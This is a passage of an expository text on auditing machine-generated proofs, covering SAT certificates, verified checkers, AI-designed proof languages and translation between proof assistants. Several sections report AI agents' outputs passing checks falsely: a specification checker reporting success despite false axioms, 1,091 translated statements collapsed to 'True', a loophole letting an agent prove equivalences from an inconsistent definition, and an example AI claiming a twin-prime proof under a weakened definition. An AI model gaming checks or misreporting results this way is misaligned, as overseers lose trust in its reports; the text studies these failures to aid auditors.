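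## Proof formats and languages designed for machines

A Lean export is unpleasant to read, but a program can convert it back into ordinary Lean notation. Certificates from automated solvers have no readable original. A solver finds its answer by making and retracting millions of guesses, and its certificate records what it derived along the way. Auditors have worked with such files for years, and their experience is useful for the harder task of auditing a proof in a language that an AI system has invented.

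The best-developed formats come from SAT (satisfiability) solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each joining true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and looks for values that make every clause true. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware designs, and mathematicians use them on problems with finitely many cases. If a solver finds suitable values, anyone can check them by substitution, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves no values to check, so the user needs a certificate.

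### A certificate small enough to do by hand

Take four clauses about two variables:

```
1.  a or b
2.  a or not b
3.  not a or b
4.  not a or not b
```

No values satisfy all four clauses, since each of the four possible choices breaks one of them. With thousands of variables, there are too many choices to list, so a certificate relies on unit propagation, the rule that if all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true.

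Suppose that *a* is false. Clause 1 then forces *b* to be true, and clause 2 fails, because *a* and "not *b*" are both false. So *a* must be true, and "*a*" becomes clause 5. Clause 5 makes *a* true, so clause 3 forces *b* to be true, and clause 4 fails. This failure doesn't depend on any supposition, so the original clauses contradict one another. Solvers record this as the empty clause, which has no parts, so no values can make it true.

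In the solver's files, 1 stands for *a*, 2 for *b*, a minus sign for "not", and 0 for the end of a list. The whole proof looks like this in the two standard formats:

```
DRAT        LRAT
1 0         5 1 0 1 2 0
0           6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The DRAT file contains only the new clauses, "*a*" and then the empty clause, so the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each step. The LRAT file numbers each new clause and, after the first 0, lists the clauses that justify it, in the order the checker should use them. Its first line means "clause 5 is *a*, by clauses 1 and 2". An LRAT checker never searches, so it is fast, and it is simple enough to verify. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Marijn Heule and colleagues proved such a checker correct in the proof assistant ACL2. According to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), it checked a proof with 68,667 added clauses in under nine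 seconds.

Most solvers still write DRAT, so a separate program called DRAT-trim adds the hints. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim for this, because a sound LRAT checker rejects any step that its hints don't justify.

RAT stands for resolution asymmetric tautology, a kind of step that the small example doesn't need. A RAT step may add a clause that does not follow from the others, as long as adding it cannot make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable. For instance, a solver may introduce a new variable *c* to abbreviate "*a* and *b*" and add the clause "*c* or not *a* or not *b*". The earlier clauses don't mention *c*, so they cannot imply the new one, but any values that satisfy them also satisfy the new clause if *c* is given the right value. Mathematicians reason similarly when they write "without loss of generality". The D in DRAT stands for deletion. A proof may also drop clauses that it no longer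 needs, so the checker uses less memory.

### The 200-terabyte proof

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

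Their encoding has a variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses:

```
x3 or x4 or x5
not x3 or not x4 or not x5
```

Each triple takes two clauses, one to rule out three blue numbers and one to rule out three red ones. There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so the whole problem takes 18,944 clauses. Swapping the colours turns one solution into another, so Heule and colleagues fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples. They then split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

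The resulting DRAT proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. The published file is instead a 68-gigabyte description of how to split the problem. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check the proof in about another 16,000.

There is a partial explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. If 2,520 is red, every valid colouring up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and makes 625 and 7,800 blue. Each of these pairs forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. But only the computation shows that every valid colouring must give those four numbers these colours. Heule and colleagues describe solver proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information", and they leave open whether a readable proof of their theorem exists.

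### Checking files of this size

Heule and colleagues checked their proof with an unverified program. Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp repeated the check with a verified program, as *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports. Their regenerated proof took up 175 terabytes, and adding hints in GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT, increased its size to 389 terabytes. The check took 2,608 days of processor time, spread over many machines, but the checker used at most 67 megabytes of memory.

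The newer checker cake_lpr reads LRAT and a more compact extension of it. It is written in CakeML, so its correctness theorem, like that of the proof assistant Candle, covers the machine code but relies on a model of the processor. The theorem states that if the program prints its success message, the input file contains an unsatisfiable formula. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) explains that cake_lpr streams a proof line by line, so the proof file never has to fit in memory.

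For very large proofs, cake_lpr can divide the work among machines. A short top-level proof lists the main clauses, and each machine checks one stretch of it. Each check shows that if the formula at the start of the stretch is satisfiable, so is the formula at the end. The empty clause is unsatisfiable, so if the stretches join up from the original clauses to the empty clause, the original clauses must be unsatisfiable too. A last run of cake_lpr compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, to confirm that no stretch is missing and that every machine used the same files.

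Tan and colleagues tried this on a proof of one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns sequences of +1 and −1. The proof is smaller than the Pythagorean one, with about 20 million added clauses. Checking it took 65 minutes on one thread and one minute on 128 threads. The Pythagorean proof is already divided into a million separate cases, so the same method should suit it.

Verified checkers matter because widely used unverified ones have been wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a defect in DRAT-trim, which can check proofs as well as convert them. The program treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads `-010` as −8. Given the clauses `8` and `-010`, which concern different variables and are compatible, it finds a contradiction and accepts a one-line proof. A companion program for LRAT accepts the empty clause with no hints, so it accepts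 proofs that some satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. Philipp's verified checkers reject these proofs. The Pythagorean result does not depend on DRAT-trim being correct, because Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp confirmed it with a verified checker.

### Whether the clauses encode the problem

Even a perfect checker establishes only that 18,944 clauses contradict one another. The certificate contains nothing about squares or colourings, so if the program that wrote the clauses had a bug, the certificate could be valid even though the theorem about triples remained unproved.

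If the program left out some triples, an "unsatisfiable" answer would still hold for the full list, because the remaining clauses are true requirements on any colouring, and if they contradict one another then so does the full list. But if the program wrongly included 3, 4, 6 as a triple, the contradiction might depend on that extra clause. An auditor of an "unsatisfiable" result should therefore check that the original problem requires every clause in the file.

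Heule and colleagues generated the clauses with 19 lines of C, short enough for a person to check. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp list the parts of the original proof that still relied on informal argument or unverified software. These included the link between clauses and colourings, the C program, the checker, the principle of splitting into cases, and the handling of formulas too large to edit by hand. They did not claim that any of these was wrong. They stated the colouring problem in the proof assistant Coq, generated the clauses there, and proved that the clauses are satisfiable exactly when a valid colouring up to the chosen limit exists. They also proved that fixing a colour loses no generality and that refuting every case refutes the whole formula. The claim about colourings now rests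 on Coq and a program generated by Coq's extraction tool, and no longer depends on the C program.

A solver can also misread its own input. Philipp gives an example with Sundance, an SMT solver, which is a more general kind of solver that also handles arithmetic. The input assumes *x* = 1 inside a temporary scope, closes the scope, and then assumes *x* = 2. Only *x* = 2 is still in force, so there is no contradiction. Sundance ignores the commands that open and close scopes, so it answers "unsatisfiable" and supplies a proof that *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 contradict each other. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepts this proof, which is valid but is about the wrong problem. The remedy is for the checker to read the original input itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

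### Raw equations: Wolfram's axiom

An encoding gap isn't the only reason why a checked proof may leave people unsatisfied. Equational provers, which derive new equations from old ones until the desired equation turns up, can work on statements short enough to fit on one line and still produce proofs that nobody follows. The best-known example is an axiom for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". It uses a single operation, written •:

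```
((a•b)•c) • (a•((a•c)•a)) = c
```

Stephen Wolfram found on 29 January 2000 that this one equation is enough to derive all of Boolean algebra. He also showed that no simpler axiom would do, and writes that the axiom is about half as complicated as anyone had thought possible. In his 2025 essay *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, he credits the theorem to himself "with Mathematica", his company's software.

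One half of the claim is easy to check, because the equation holds for all eight combinations of true and false when *a*•*b* means "not both *a* and *b*". The other half requires deriving the familiar laws, such as *a*•*b* = *b*•*a*, from the axiom alone. The prover can only substitute an expression for a variable or replace one side of a known equation with the other.

A single step shows what happens. Write *p* for (*x*•*y*)•*z*. The axiom, with *x*, *y*, *z* in place of *a*, *b*, *c*, equates *p*•(*x*•((*x*•*z*)•*x*)) with *z*. Now use the axiom again, this time with *p* for *a*, the long bracket *x*•((*x*•*z*)•*x*) for *b*, and *w* for *c*. Its first part, *a*•*b*, collapses to *z*, which leaves

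```
(z•w) • (p•((p•w)•p)) = w
```

or, without the abbreviation,

```
(z•w) • (((x•y)•z) • ((((x•y)•z)•w) • ((x•y)•z))) = w
```

This equation follows from the axiom, and a reader can confirm it in a minute, but it is longer than the axiom and doesn't obviously help prove commutativity. A prover generates many such equations and keeps the ones that turn out to be useful, so its raw output reads like a list of equally arbitrary lines. The name *p* was the only thing added to help the reader, and the prover works without it.

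This format is nearly ideal for an auditor because it has two rules, both obviously sound, and the statement needs no decoding. The proof is still opaque, so a readable format does not guarantee a readable argument. The derivation also does not show that no shorter axiom works. That claim requires ruling out each shorter candidate, for example by finding a structure in which the candidate holds and Boolean algebra fails.

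### Languages for AI systems, and by them

The published proof languages for AI systems look more like a textbook than like LRAT. In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) redesigned Isabelle's proof language for language models as MiniLang. They trained two models on MiniLang, which did up to 29% better on PISA, a benchmark of Isabelle theorems, than the same models writing Isabelle's usual language.

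A later paper, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026), explains the design. Models reason more readily in natural language than in formal languages, presumably because they were trained on far more of it. MiniLang therefore has commands that resemble steps in a pen-and-paper proof, such as unfolding a definition. Other commands outline the argument, and automated provers fill in the details. The grammar is tiny. A proof is a sequence of commands, some of which open blocks that `NEXT` separates and `END` closes. People may well find MiniLang easier to read than ordinary Isabelle. It also adds little to the auditor's work, since Isabelle's kernel still has to accept the resulting theorem.

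People designed MiniLang, and AI systems have rarely devised a proof language themselves. Nobody appears to have published a mathematical theorem whose only proof is in an AI-devised language. The nearest case is Philipp's project, in which AI agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, extended two solvers to write certificates in new formats. The agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code, but a person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

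One of the new formats is for the SMT solver z3. The example that Philipp gives refutes three assumptions: *a* = *b*, *p*(*a*) and not *p*(*b*). Any person can see the contradiction at once. The certificate takes eight steps, of which the sixth is

```
(infer $47 (not $24) (cong $47 (prem $24) (cc $33 $44 0)))
```

Here `$24` stands for *a* = *b*, and `$33` and `$44` stand for *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*). The step adds the clause "*p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) have the same truth value, or *a* and *b* are different". Other steps use LRAT-style hints, or give multipliers for a set of inequalities that make them add up to a contradiction. When z3 cannot justify a step, it must write an explicit hole, which always fails the check.

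Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, sent to z3. The programs were the project's own, however, and he warns that this result does not predict how much of other people's code the format would cover.

### How to audit an unknown proof language

Suppose that an AI system delivers a refutation of the four clauses from the beginning of this section, in a notation of its own:

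```
1: +a +b
2: +a -b
3: -a +b
4: -a -b
5: 1*2 > +a
6: 3*4 > -a
7: 5*6 > .
```

The only documentation is that `*` combines two lines and cancels opposites, and that `.` is a contradiction. The proof looks plausible. An auditor who wants to rely on the language and on larger proofs written in it has five things to do.

1. Obtain a complete grammar and all the checking rules. "Cancels opposites" could mean that `*` cancels one opposite pair or that it cancels every opposite pair. In lines 5 to 7 there is only ever one pair to cancel, so this file gives no clue. The grammar also has to settle trivial matters, such as what a leading zero means, because DRAT-trim shows that a trivial matter can be enough to prove a falsehood. Without this step, two checkers may disagree about what counts as a proof, and the author of the file can rely on whichever reading suits it.

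2. Interpret every line and every rule in a known logic. Here `+a -b` becomes "*a* or not *b*", `.` becomes "false", and `*` becomes the claim that the two old lines together imply the new one. How to encode a whole logic in another belongs to the next section. An auditor can test an interpretation on small examples with known answers. Philipp's agents wrote a definition of what logic programs mean, evaluated it on 615 tiny programs, and compared the results with those of an established solver, which agreed every time. Without an interpretation, a checker can confirm that a file obeys the rules of a game, and nobody can tell what winning it means.

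3. Prove each rule sound. If `*` cancels one pair, the proof is short. Suppose that "*x* or A" and "not *x* or B" are both true. If *x* is true then B must be, and if *x* is false then A must be, so "A or B" is true either way. If `*` cancels every pair, the proof breaks down. From "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*" the rule produces a contradiction, yet both lines are true when *a* is true and *b* is false. The AI system may write the soundness proofs, since a kernel checks them. When a rule has no proof in the known logic, it is either wrong or amounts to a new axiom, and the auditor has to decide whether to believe it.

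4. Test the checker on false statements. A checker with the bad version of `*` accepts every valid proof that the good version accepts, so no collection of valid proofs will expose it. The file that exposes it has lines 1 and 4 followed by `1*4 > .`, which a correct checker must reject. Such tests are worthwhile even after a soundness proof, because the proof may not cover the whole program. During Philipp's project, one altered checker passed formal verification and printed "verified" for every proof that it had rejected. Someone had swapped the two commands that report the verdict, and the theorem said nothing about them. The agents later extended the theorem to cover that part.

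5. Restate the final theorem in a familiar language. The audit should end with a theorem in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that no values of *a* and *b* satisfy the four clauses, and the auditor should write those clauses from the original problem instead of copying them from the file. Skipping this step leaves room for an error like Sundance's, where everything checks and the theorem is about something else. For SAT certificates the route is already familiar, and *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) is about building one in Lean.

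Proving the rules one at a time has a pitfall, because a rule that is sound in one setting may be unsound in another. For example, RAT steps and arithmetic steps are each sound alone but can be unsound together. Suppose that the only clause is "*x* > 0". A SAT solver treats "*x* > 0" and "*x* < 0" as unrelated true-or-false variables. No clause contains "not *x* < 0", so a RAT step may add "*x* < 0", which is harmless for such variables. If the format then lets an arithmetic step add the fact that *x* cannot be both positive and negative, the proof reaches a contradiction, even though any positive number satisfies the original clause. Philipp's format for z3 therefore leaves out RAT steps.

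An auditor with only one proof to check can translate it, step by step, into a language with a trusted kernel instead of proving a general soundness theorem. If the translation succeeds, it no longer matters whether the original rules were sound. The translation must start from the right statement, though, so the auditor still has to do the last step of the audit and check that statement.

### When one system supplies both the language and its meaning

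The audit is weakest when the AI system that invented a language also explains it, although that system is the obvious candidate to do so. Suppose it supplies an interpretation under which every line of the toy language, including `.`, stands for some true statement. Every rule is then sound, even the version of `*` that cancels too much, and Isabelle or Lean will confirm the soundness theorem. The theorem is worthless, because a proof that ends in `.` no longer shows that anything is contradictory. A careful reader would notice this in such a small language. In a large one, a single inconsistent assumption among hundreds of lines can cause the same problem, even without any intention to deceive.

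Philipp's project came close to this. Its agents wrote a formal description of the intermediate language that Verus uses, and a program to confirm that each query to z3 matched it. That program reported full success in every round, but four of six independent reviews found the description faulty. Some reviewers gave counterexamples showing that it admitted false axioms. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a file with a crafted symbol that two of the project's programs split up differently, and the system certified a false result end to end.

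The reviewers were also AI agents, which suggests that a model can find another agent's mistakes when its task is to look for them. But nearly all the agents ran the same model, and Philipp acknowledges that working separately did not make their errors independent. The danger is limited for proofs, because a faulty proof would be accepted only if the kernel also failed. Specifications have no such check, so if the model misunderstands a standard in the same way each time, the author, the reviewer and the second implementer may all agree on the error.

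That leaves the specification to people, who have much less to read than the size of the project suggests. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the checkers. A person has to review about 2,500 lines of Isabelle specifications and about as many lines of their Rust counterparts. This is still a lot of dense text for one reader, and some of the code that reads input files is also trusted, although no person has read it. When a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into one such component, the agents' original tests missed 15, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

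Philipp suggests using a different model family for one agent in each pair. This would help with errors that come from one model's habits. It would help more if the auditor, or someone else outside the project, wrote down the final theorem and a few known falsehoods before looking at the system's own interpretation. In the toy language, that means writing down the four clauses, and the two clauses that must not lead to a contradiction, which takes about a minute.

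## Translating proofs from one proof assistant to another

A second Lean checker guards against bugs in the first, but both rely on Lean's logic. If an auditor translates the proof into Isabelle or Rocq, unrelated software checks it in a different logic. People who know the new system but not Lean can then also study the result and build on it. Most research on translation aims at this kind of reuse, because much of formal mathematics exists in only one system. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) gives the examples of the Feit–Thompson odd-order theorem, available only in Rocq, and the definition of perfectoid spaces, available only in Lean.

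A proof can be translated by fixed rules or by a language model. A rule-based translator converts each step in the low-level record of a proof, much as a compiler does, so it doesn't matter what the theorem is about. Rocq has a plugin of this kind, rocq-lean-import, which reads the files that Lean exports. A language model instead rewrites the source file in the other system's language. The target system checks the result and rejects a mistaken proof, but it may well accept a mistranslated theorem statement.

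### Implication in Dedukti

Translating directly between every two of ten proof assistants would require 90 programs, one for each direction of each pair. Vaishnav (2025) recommends going through a central language instead, which requires only 20, one into it and one out of it for each system. Such a language is called a logical framework because it can express the rules of many different logics. OpenTheory is a narrower shared format for proof assistants that use higher-order logic, such as HOL Light and HOL4. Dedukti is a logical framework for a much wider range of systems. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) describes Holide, a tool that translated OpenTheory's whole standard library into Dedukti.

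To describe a logic in Dedukti, one declares some symbols and some rewrite rules. Three symbols and one rule are enough for implication:

```
Prop : Type
Prf  : Prop → Type
imp  : Prop → Prop → Prop

Prf (imp a b)  ↪  Prf a → Prf b
```

The first line introduces a type whose members are propositions. The second gives each proposition `a` a type `Prf a`, whose members are the proofs of `a`. The third lets us form the proposition "a implies b". The rewrite rule makes a proof of "a implies b" the same as a function that turns proofs of `a` into proofs of `b`.

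Now take a two-line proof that *p* implies *p*, in the style of HOL Light:

```
1.  p ⊢ p              assume p
2.    ⊢ p implies p    discharge the assumption
```

The symbol ⊢ separates assumptions from the conclusion. The assumption in line 1 becomes a variable `h` of type `Prf p`, and since the conclusion is the same proposition, `h` also serves as its proof. Discharging an assumption becomes the construction of a function, so the whole proof is

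```
λ h : Prf p, h
```

which takes a proof of *p* and returns it. Its type is `Prf p → Prf p`. The theorem requires the type `Prf (imp p p)`, which the rewrite rule turns into `Prf p → Prf p`, so Dedukti accepts the proof. The other basic rule for implication, which derives *b* from "*a* implies *b*" and *a*, becomes the application of a function to an argument.

In LF, an older framework without rewrite rules, the translator would have to declare a constant for each of these two logical rules and mention it each time a proof uses the rule. Dedukti's proofs are therefore shorter. Another program translates the Dedukti proof to Rocq by replacing `Prf p` with `p` and `imp` with Rocq's own arrow. The result, `fun h : p => h`, is an ordinary Rocq proof.

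An encoding can be wrong. If somebody wrote the right-hand side of the rule as `Prf b → Prf a`, this proof would still pass, because "*p* implies *p*" is the same in both directions. Rocq would catch the mistake in less symmetrical proofs, so an auditor who also checks the proof in Rocq doesn't have to trust the encoding of the proof steps. An auditor who instead uses Dedukti as the checker, as *Mixing HOL and Coq in Dedukti (Extended Abstract)* (2015) suggests, has to trust both the encoding and Dedukti's small kernel.

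### Where the logics disagree

Translating from HOL Light to Rocq is easier than the reverse because HOL Light has the simpler logic, but Rocq still needs three extra axioms. One makes functions equal when they agree on every input. The other two correspond to Lean's axioms about equivalent propositions and about choosing an object. Blanqui and Gontard point out that these axioms aren't obviously consistent with Rocq's logic. They contradicted older versions of Rocq, and its developers changed the logic from version 8.0 on, partly to allow them. The translated theorems therefore depend on Rocq plus three axioms that closely resemble HOL Light's own, so the translation doesn't address an auditor's doubts about how HOL Light chooses objects.

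The reverse direction is much harder. Rocq and Lean have dependent types, which are types that mention values, such as the type of lists of length *n*. HOL Light does not, and eliminating them in general is an open problem. Even with a general method, a translator from Lean to HOL Light would have to leave out some theorems or add axioms, because Lean's logic can prove that HOL Light's higher-order logic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem higher-order logic cannot prove this about itself.

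Lean's rules for equality cause a subtler problem. Suppose that a type *D*(*h*) mentions a proof *h*, and that *k* is another proof of the same proposition. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so it accepts an element of *D*(*h*) wherever an element of *D*(*k*) is required, and the proof term doesn't record the switch. In a system without this rule, the two types are different, so the translator has to find every such place and insert an explicit conversion. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, first use a tool called Lean4Less to rewrite the proof in a smaller version of Lean's logic, then apply their own translation to convert the result to Dedukti.

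Lean's universes, which are types whose members are themselves types, also need careful translation. Lean treats the universe levels max(*u*, *v*) and max(*v*, *u*) as equal, but a Dedukti rule that swapped *u* and *v* would apply to its own output and never stop. Blanqui and Vaishnav give a type-preserving translation, which turns well-typed terms of the smaller logic into well-typed Dedukti terms, so valid proofs remain valid. An auditor who relies on Dedukti's check also needs to know that a statement is provable in the encoding only if it is provable in Lean.

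### Two versions of the real numbers

Even if the logic causes no problems, a theorem about HOL Light's real numbers becomes a Rocq theorem about a copy of those numbers, which no Rocq user works with. To be useful, the translated theorem has to be about Rocq's own real numbers, which are constructed quite differently.

HOL Light starts from functions *f* on the whole numbers that satisfy

```
|m·f(n) − n·f(m)| ≤ B·(m + n)    for some fixed B and all m, n
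```

This condition makes *f*(*n*)/*n* approach a limit, which is the number *f* represents. For example, the function that rounds *n*√2 down to a whole number satisfies it with *B* = 1. Its values at 1, 10 and 100 are 1, 14 and 141, so *f*(*n*)/*n* is 1, 1.4 and 1.41, approaching √2. Functions with the same limit represent the same number. Pairs of non-negative numbers then represent differences, which adds the negative numbers. Rocq's standard library builds its real numbers on a constructive version that needs no axioms.

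Blanqui and Gontard proved in Rocq that both constructions satisfy the usual laws of arithmetic and order, and that in both every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Any two systems with these properties match one to one in a way that respects addition, multiplication and order. A one-to-one matching that didn't respect addition might pair HOL Light's 2 with Rocq's 7 and HOL Light's 4 with Rocq's 4, which would turn 2 + 2 = 4 into 7 + 7 = 4.

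Researchers call such a correspondence between definitions an alignment, and a formal alignment if someone has proved that the replacement is legitimate. Proving this is manageable for HOL Light because each definition there amounts to a few equations, and later proofs rely only on those equations. Any Rocq object that satisfies the same equations can therefore replace the original. For instance, HOL Light's addition is some function with 0 + *n* = *n* and S(*m*) + *n* = S(*m* + *n*), where S gives the next number. Rocq's addition satisfies both equations, and induction shows that no other function does, so the two are equal. Blanqui and Gontard wrote a tactic for this argument. It worked, sometimes with help, for 71 of the 72 recursive functions they tried it on. Their alignments take about 8,000 lines of Rocq in total.

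Definitions with the same name in two proof assistants don't always match. HOL Light measures the length of a vector by the Euclidean norm, so (3, 4) has length 5. Mathcomp-analysis, a Rocq library, uses the largest coordinate, which gives 4. One of the translated theorems is the ratio test, which says that a series converges if each term is at most *c* times as long as the one before, for some *c* below 1. Take *c* = 0.9 and the successive terms (1, 1) and (1.2, 0). Their Euclidean lengths are about 1.41 and 1.2, which meet the condition, but their largest coordinates are 1 and 1.2, which don't. A translator that used Rocq's existing norm would have produced a different theorem, so Blanqui and Gontard defined the Euclidean norm in Rocq and proved how the two norms are related.

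Programs can look for candidate alignments by comparing the properties proved about concepts in each library. Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2014), in *Matching concepts across HOL libraries*, found 398 matching pairs in this way among HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL. But according to *Sharing HOL4 and HOL Light proof knowledge* (2015), the method fails to match the complex numbers, because HOL Light has a special type for them and HOL4 uses pairs of real numbers. Even a correct match may need adjustment. In an example from *Alignment-based Translations Across Formal Systems Using Interface Theories* (2017), HOL Light's function for filtering a list takes the condition before the list, whereas the function in PVS, another proof assistant, takes the list first.

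### Size, time and lost structure

Rule-based translation now works for large libraries, but it takes substantial computing resources. Blanqui and Gontard translated HOL Light's base library and its Multivariate library, which has more than 20,000 theorems, mostly in real and complex analysis. They used a computer with 32 threads and 128 gigabytes of memory.

| HOL Light library | Size of the Rocq files | Time in HOL Light | Time in Rocq | Time in Rocq when aligned with Mathcomp |
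|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 GB | 70 seconds | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Multivariate | 91 GB | 2.5 hours, including recording the proofs | 21 hours | several days |

The files are large because HOL Light's logic works in tiny steps. Even renaming a variable inside a formula takes an explicit step, which the translation keeps. The last column is worse because every generated file loads the Mathcomp libraries, which takes more than seven seconds, while most files take less than a second to check once the libraries are loaded.

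Because of the size, the published Rocq package contains the definitions and statements without the proofs, plus a script that regenerates and checks everything. Anyone who installs the package without running the script trusts that the developers ran it correctly. That may be fine for a mathematician who wants to use the ratio test, but an auditor should run the script.

People gain little from reading a proof translated in this way, because the tactics and the outline of the argument are gone and only the small steps remain. The statements can look strange too. In the translated ratio test, a type represents the dimension of the space, which is the number of elements in that type, or 1 if the type is infinite. Rocq readers are unlikely to guess this encoding, which HOL Light has long used because it lacks dependent types.

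### Rewriting by language models

A language model can write idiomatic code and use the target system's library, so its translations are much shorter. Its success rate depends heavily on whether it can retry. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate competition problem statements into Rocq, given versions in English, Lean and Isabelle. The models translated 478 of 488 statements when given Rocq's error messages and several turns to respond to them.

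*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translation in every direction among Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, allowing one attempt without feedback. On problems from the same collection, GPT-5.5 produced a statement that the target system accepted 30.7% of the time. Across all the tests, it translated 29.1% of the statement files and 10.5% of the files with complete proofs. Newer models working as agents would surely do better. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of the proof files that contain all their own definitions, but only 5.2% of those that draw on real libraries. Lean and Rocq have closely related logics, yet translation between them was not consistently easier than translation to Isabelle or HOL Light. For language models, the mismatch between libraries therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the difference in logic.

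A translator can also mix the approaches. In *Babel-formal*, Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau give the model a low-level proof term instead of the original script and ask it to write a script in the other language. *Lean2Isabelle* describes a system that translates the statement before the proof, which lets an auditor examine the statement before anyone spends effort on proving it.

By the autumn of 2026, agents were porting whole projects. CompCert is a C compiler written in Rocq, with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program should. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing many agents ported its core to Lean in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations without adding axioms of their own. The Lean version has 391,963 lines, including comments and blank lines, against 149,038 in Rocq, which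 is far less growth than in the HOL Light translations.

The agents used about 59% of the recorded tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to review and repair the translated definitions and statements. Some translations had lost structure from the source. For example, the Rocq source defines membership in a list by two rules, one for the first element and one for the rest. An agent's Lean version instead required some element of the list to equal the given one. The definitions are logically equivalent, but later proofs needed the two rules for induction, so the agents restored them.

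### When the target system accepts the wrong theorem

Other defects in the port were more serious. The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that had turned into `True`, the proposition that holds trivially. Lean had built the files without errors, and it would have accepted a one-word proof of each statement. A successful check in the target system shows that the translated statement has a proof, but not that it matches the original statement.

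An omission can also be small enough for reviewers to miss. One theorem about floating-point numbers assumed in Rocq that the precision is greater than 0 and less than the maximum exponent. The Lean version lost both assumptions, because Lean drops background assumptions that the declaration doesn't mention. The agents noticed only when they tried to prove the theorem and found a counterexample, with precision 2 and maximum exponent 1. The proof attempt exposed this mistake because the statement had become false, but it would not expose a mistake that made the statement weaker and therefore easier to prove.

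Proving that a theorem statement and its translation are logically equivalent is too weak a check on the translation, because any two true propositions imply each other. For example, "1 = 1" is equivalent to "2 = 2", and once a compiler is proved correct, `True` is equivalent to the statement that it is correct. A useful test has to prevent the prover from proving each statement separately without relating the two.

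For each translation that Lean had accepted, Wu and colleagues took a trusted Lean version of the same problem and tried to derive each statement from the other, limiting the proof search to a small set of tactics. Both derivations succeeded for 174 of 322 translations, or 54.0%. In 16 cases only the trusted statement implied the translation, which suggests that the translation was weaker. The limited search misses some real equivalences, so failure does not prove that the meaning changed. The test can also pass a translation whose meaning did change, if the problem is so easy that the permitted tactics solve it outright. For comparison, the experts in Viennot and colleagues' study examined 150 translations by hand and found three errors.

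*lf-lean* (2026), from the company Theorem, uses a stricter test. It describes how AI agents translated the 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean. For each statement, the agent writes a Lean version, the import plugin brings it back into Rocq, and the agent must prove in Rocq that the original and the re-imported version correspond part by part. If the original applies an operation *F* to *A* and *B*, the translation must apply a matching operation to matching arguments, and the two operations must agree on all matching inputs, not only on those arguments. Under this test "1 = 1" no longer corresponds to "2 = 2", because 1 doesn't match 2.

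The agents passed this test on 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. A person spent about 15 hours on six hard ones, and the agents then finished the other 33. Theorem estimates that the equivalence proofs take up about 215,000 lines, compared with 6,000 lines of Rocq and 25,000 lines of Lean for the material itself. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026), the project's leader adds that the test is so strict that it pushes models towards copying the original's structure, even where this makes the Lean awkward.

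The strict test also has loopholes, and Theorem had to close one. If the Rocq source leaves the real numbers abstract and only assumes their properties, an agent might define them in Lean as the empty set and keep the assumption that they contain 0 and 1. The agent could then prove every required equivalence from this contradiction. The grading program therefore forbids translations that fill in abstract parts inconsistently. An auditor also has to trust the import plugin, because an equivalence proved in Rocq is about the plugin's version of the Lean code.

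Nobody has proved such an equivalence for the compiler port. Wang and colleagues rely on repeated reviews by agents and on comparisons with the original. For 18,807 test programs, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code at every stage compared. Such tests reveal little about theorem statements, which don't run. But an auditor who only wants to know whether the Lean compiler is correct can ignore most of the port. The final theorem relates C programs to assembly programs. If the Lean definitions of how those languages behave and the assumptions about external functions match CompCert's, the theorem gives the same guarantee as the original, even if the definitions in between differ.

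## Comparing the theorem that was proved with the theorem that was asked for

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 29. Suppose that an AI system claims to have proved it in Lean, and that its file contains these lines, followed by a proof:

```
def IsTwin (p : ℕ) : Prop := p.Prime

theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ IsTwin p
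```

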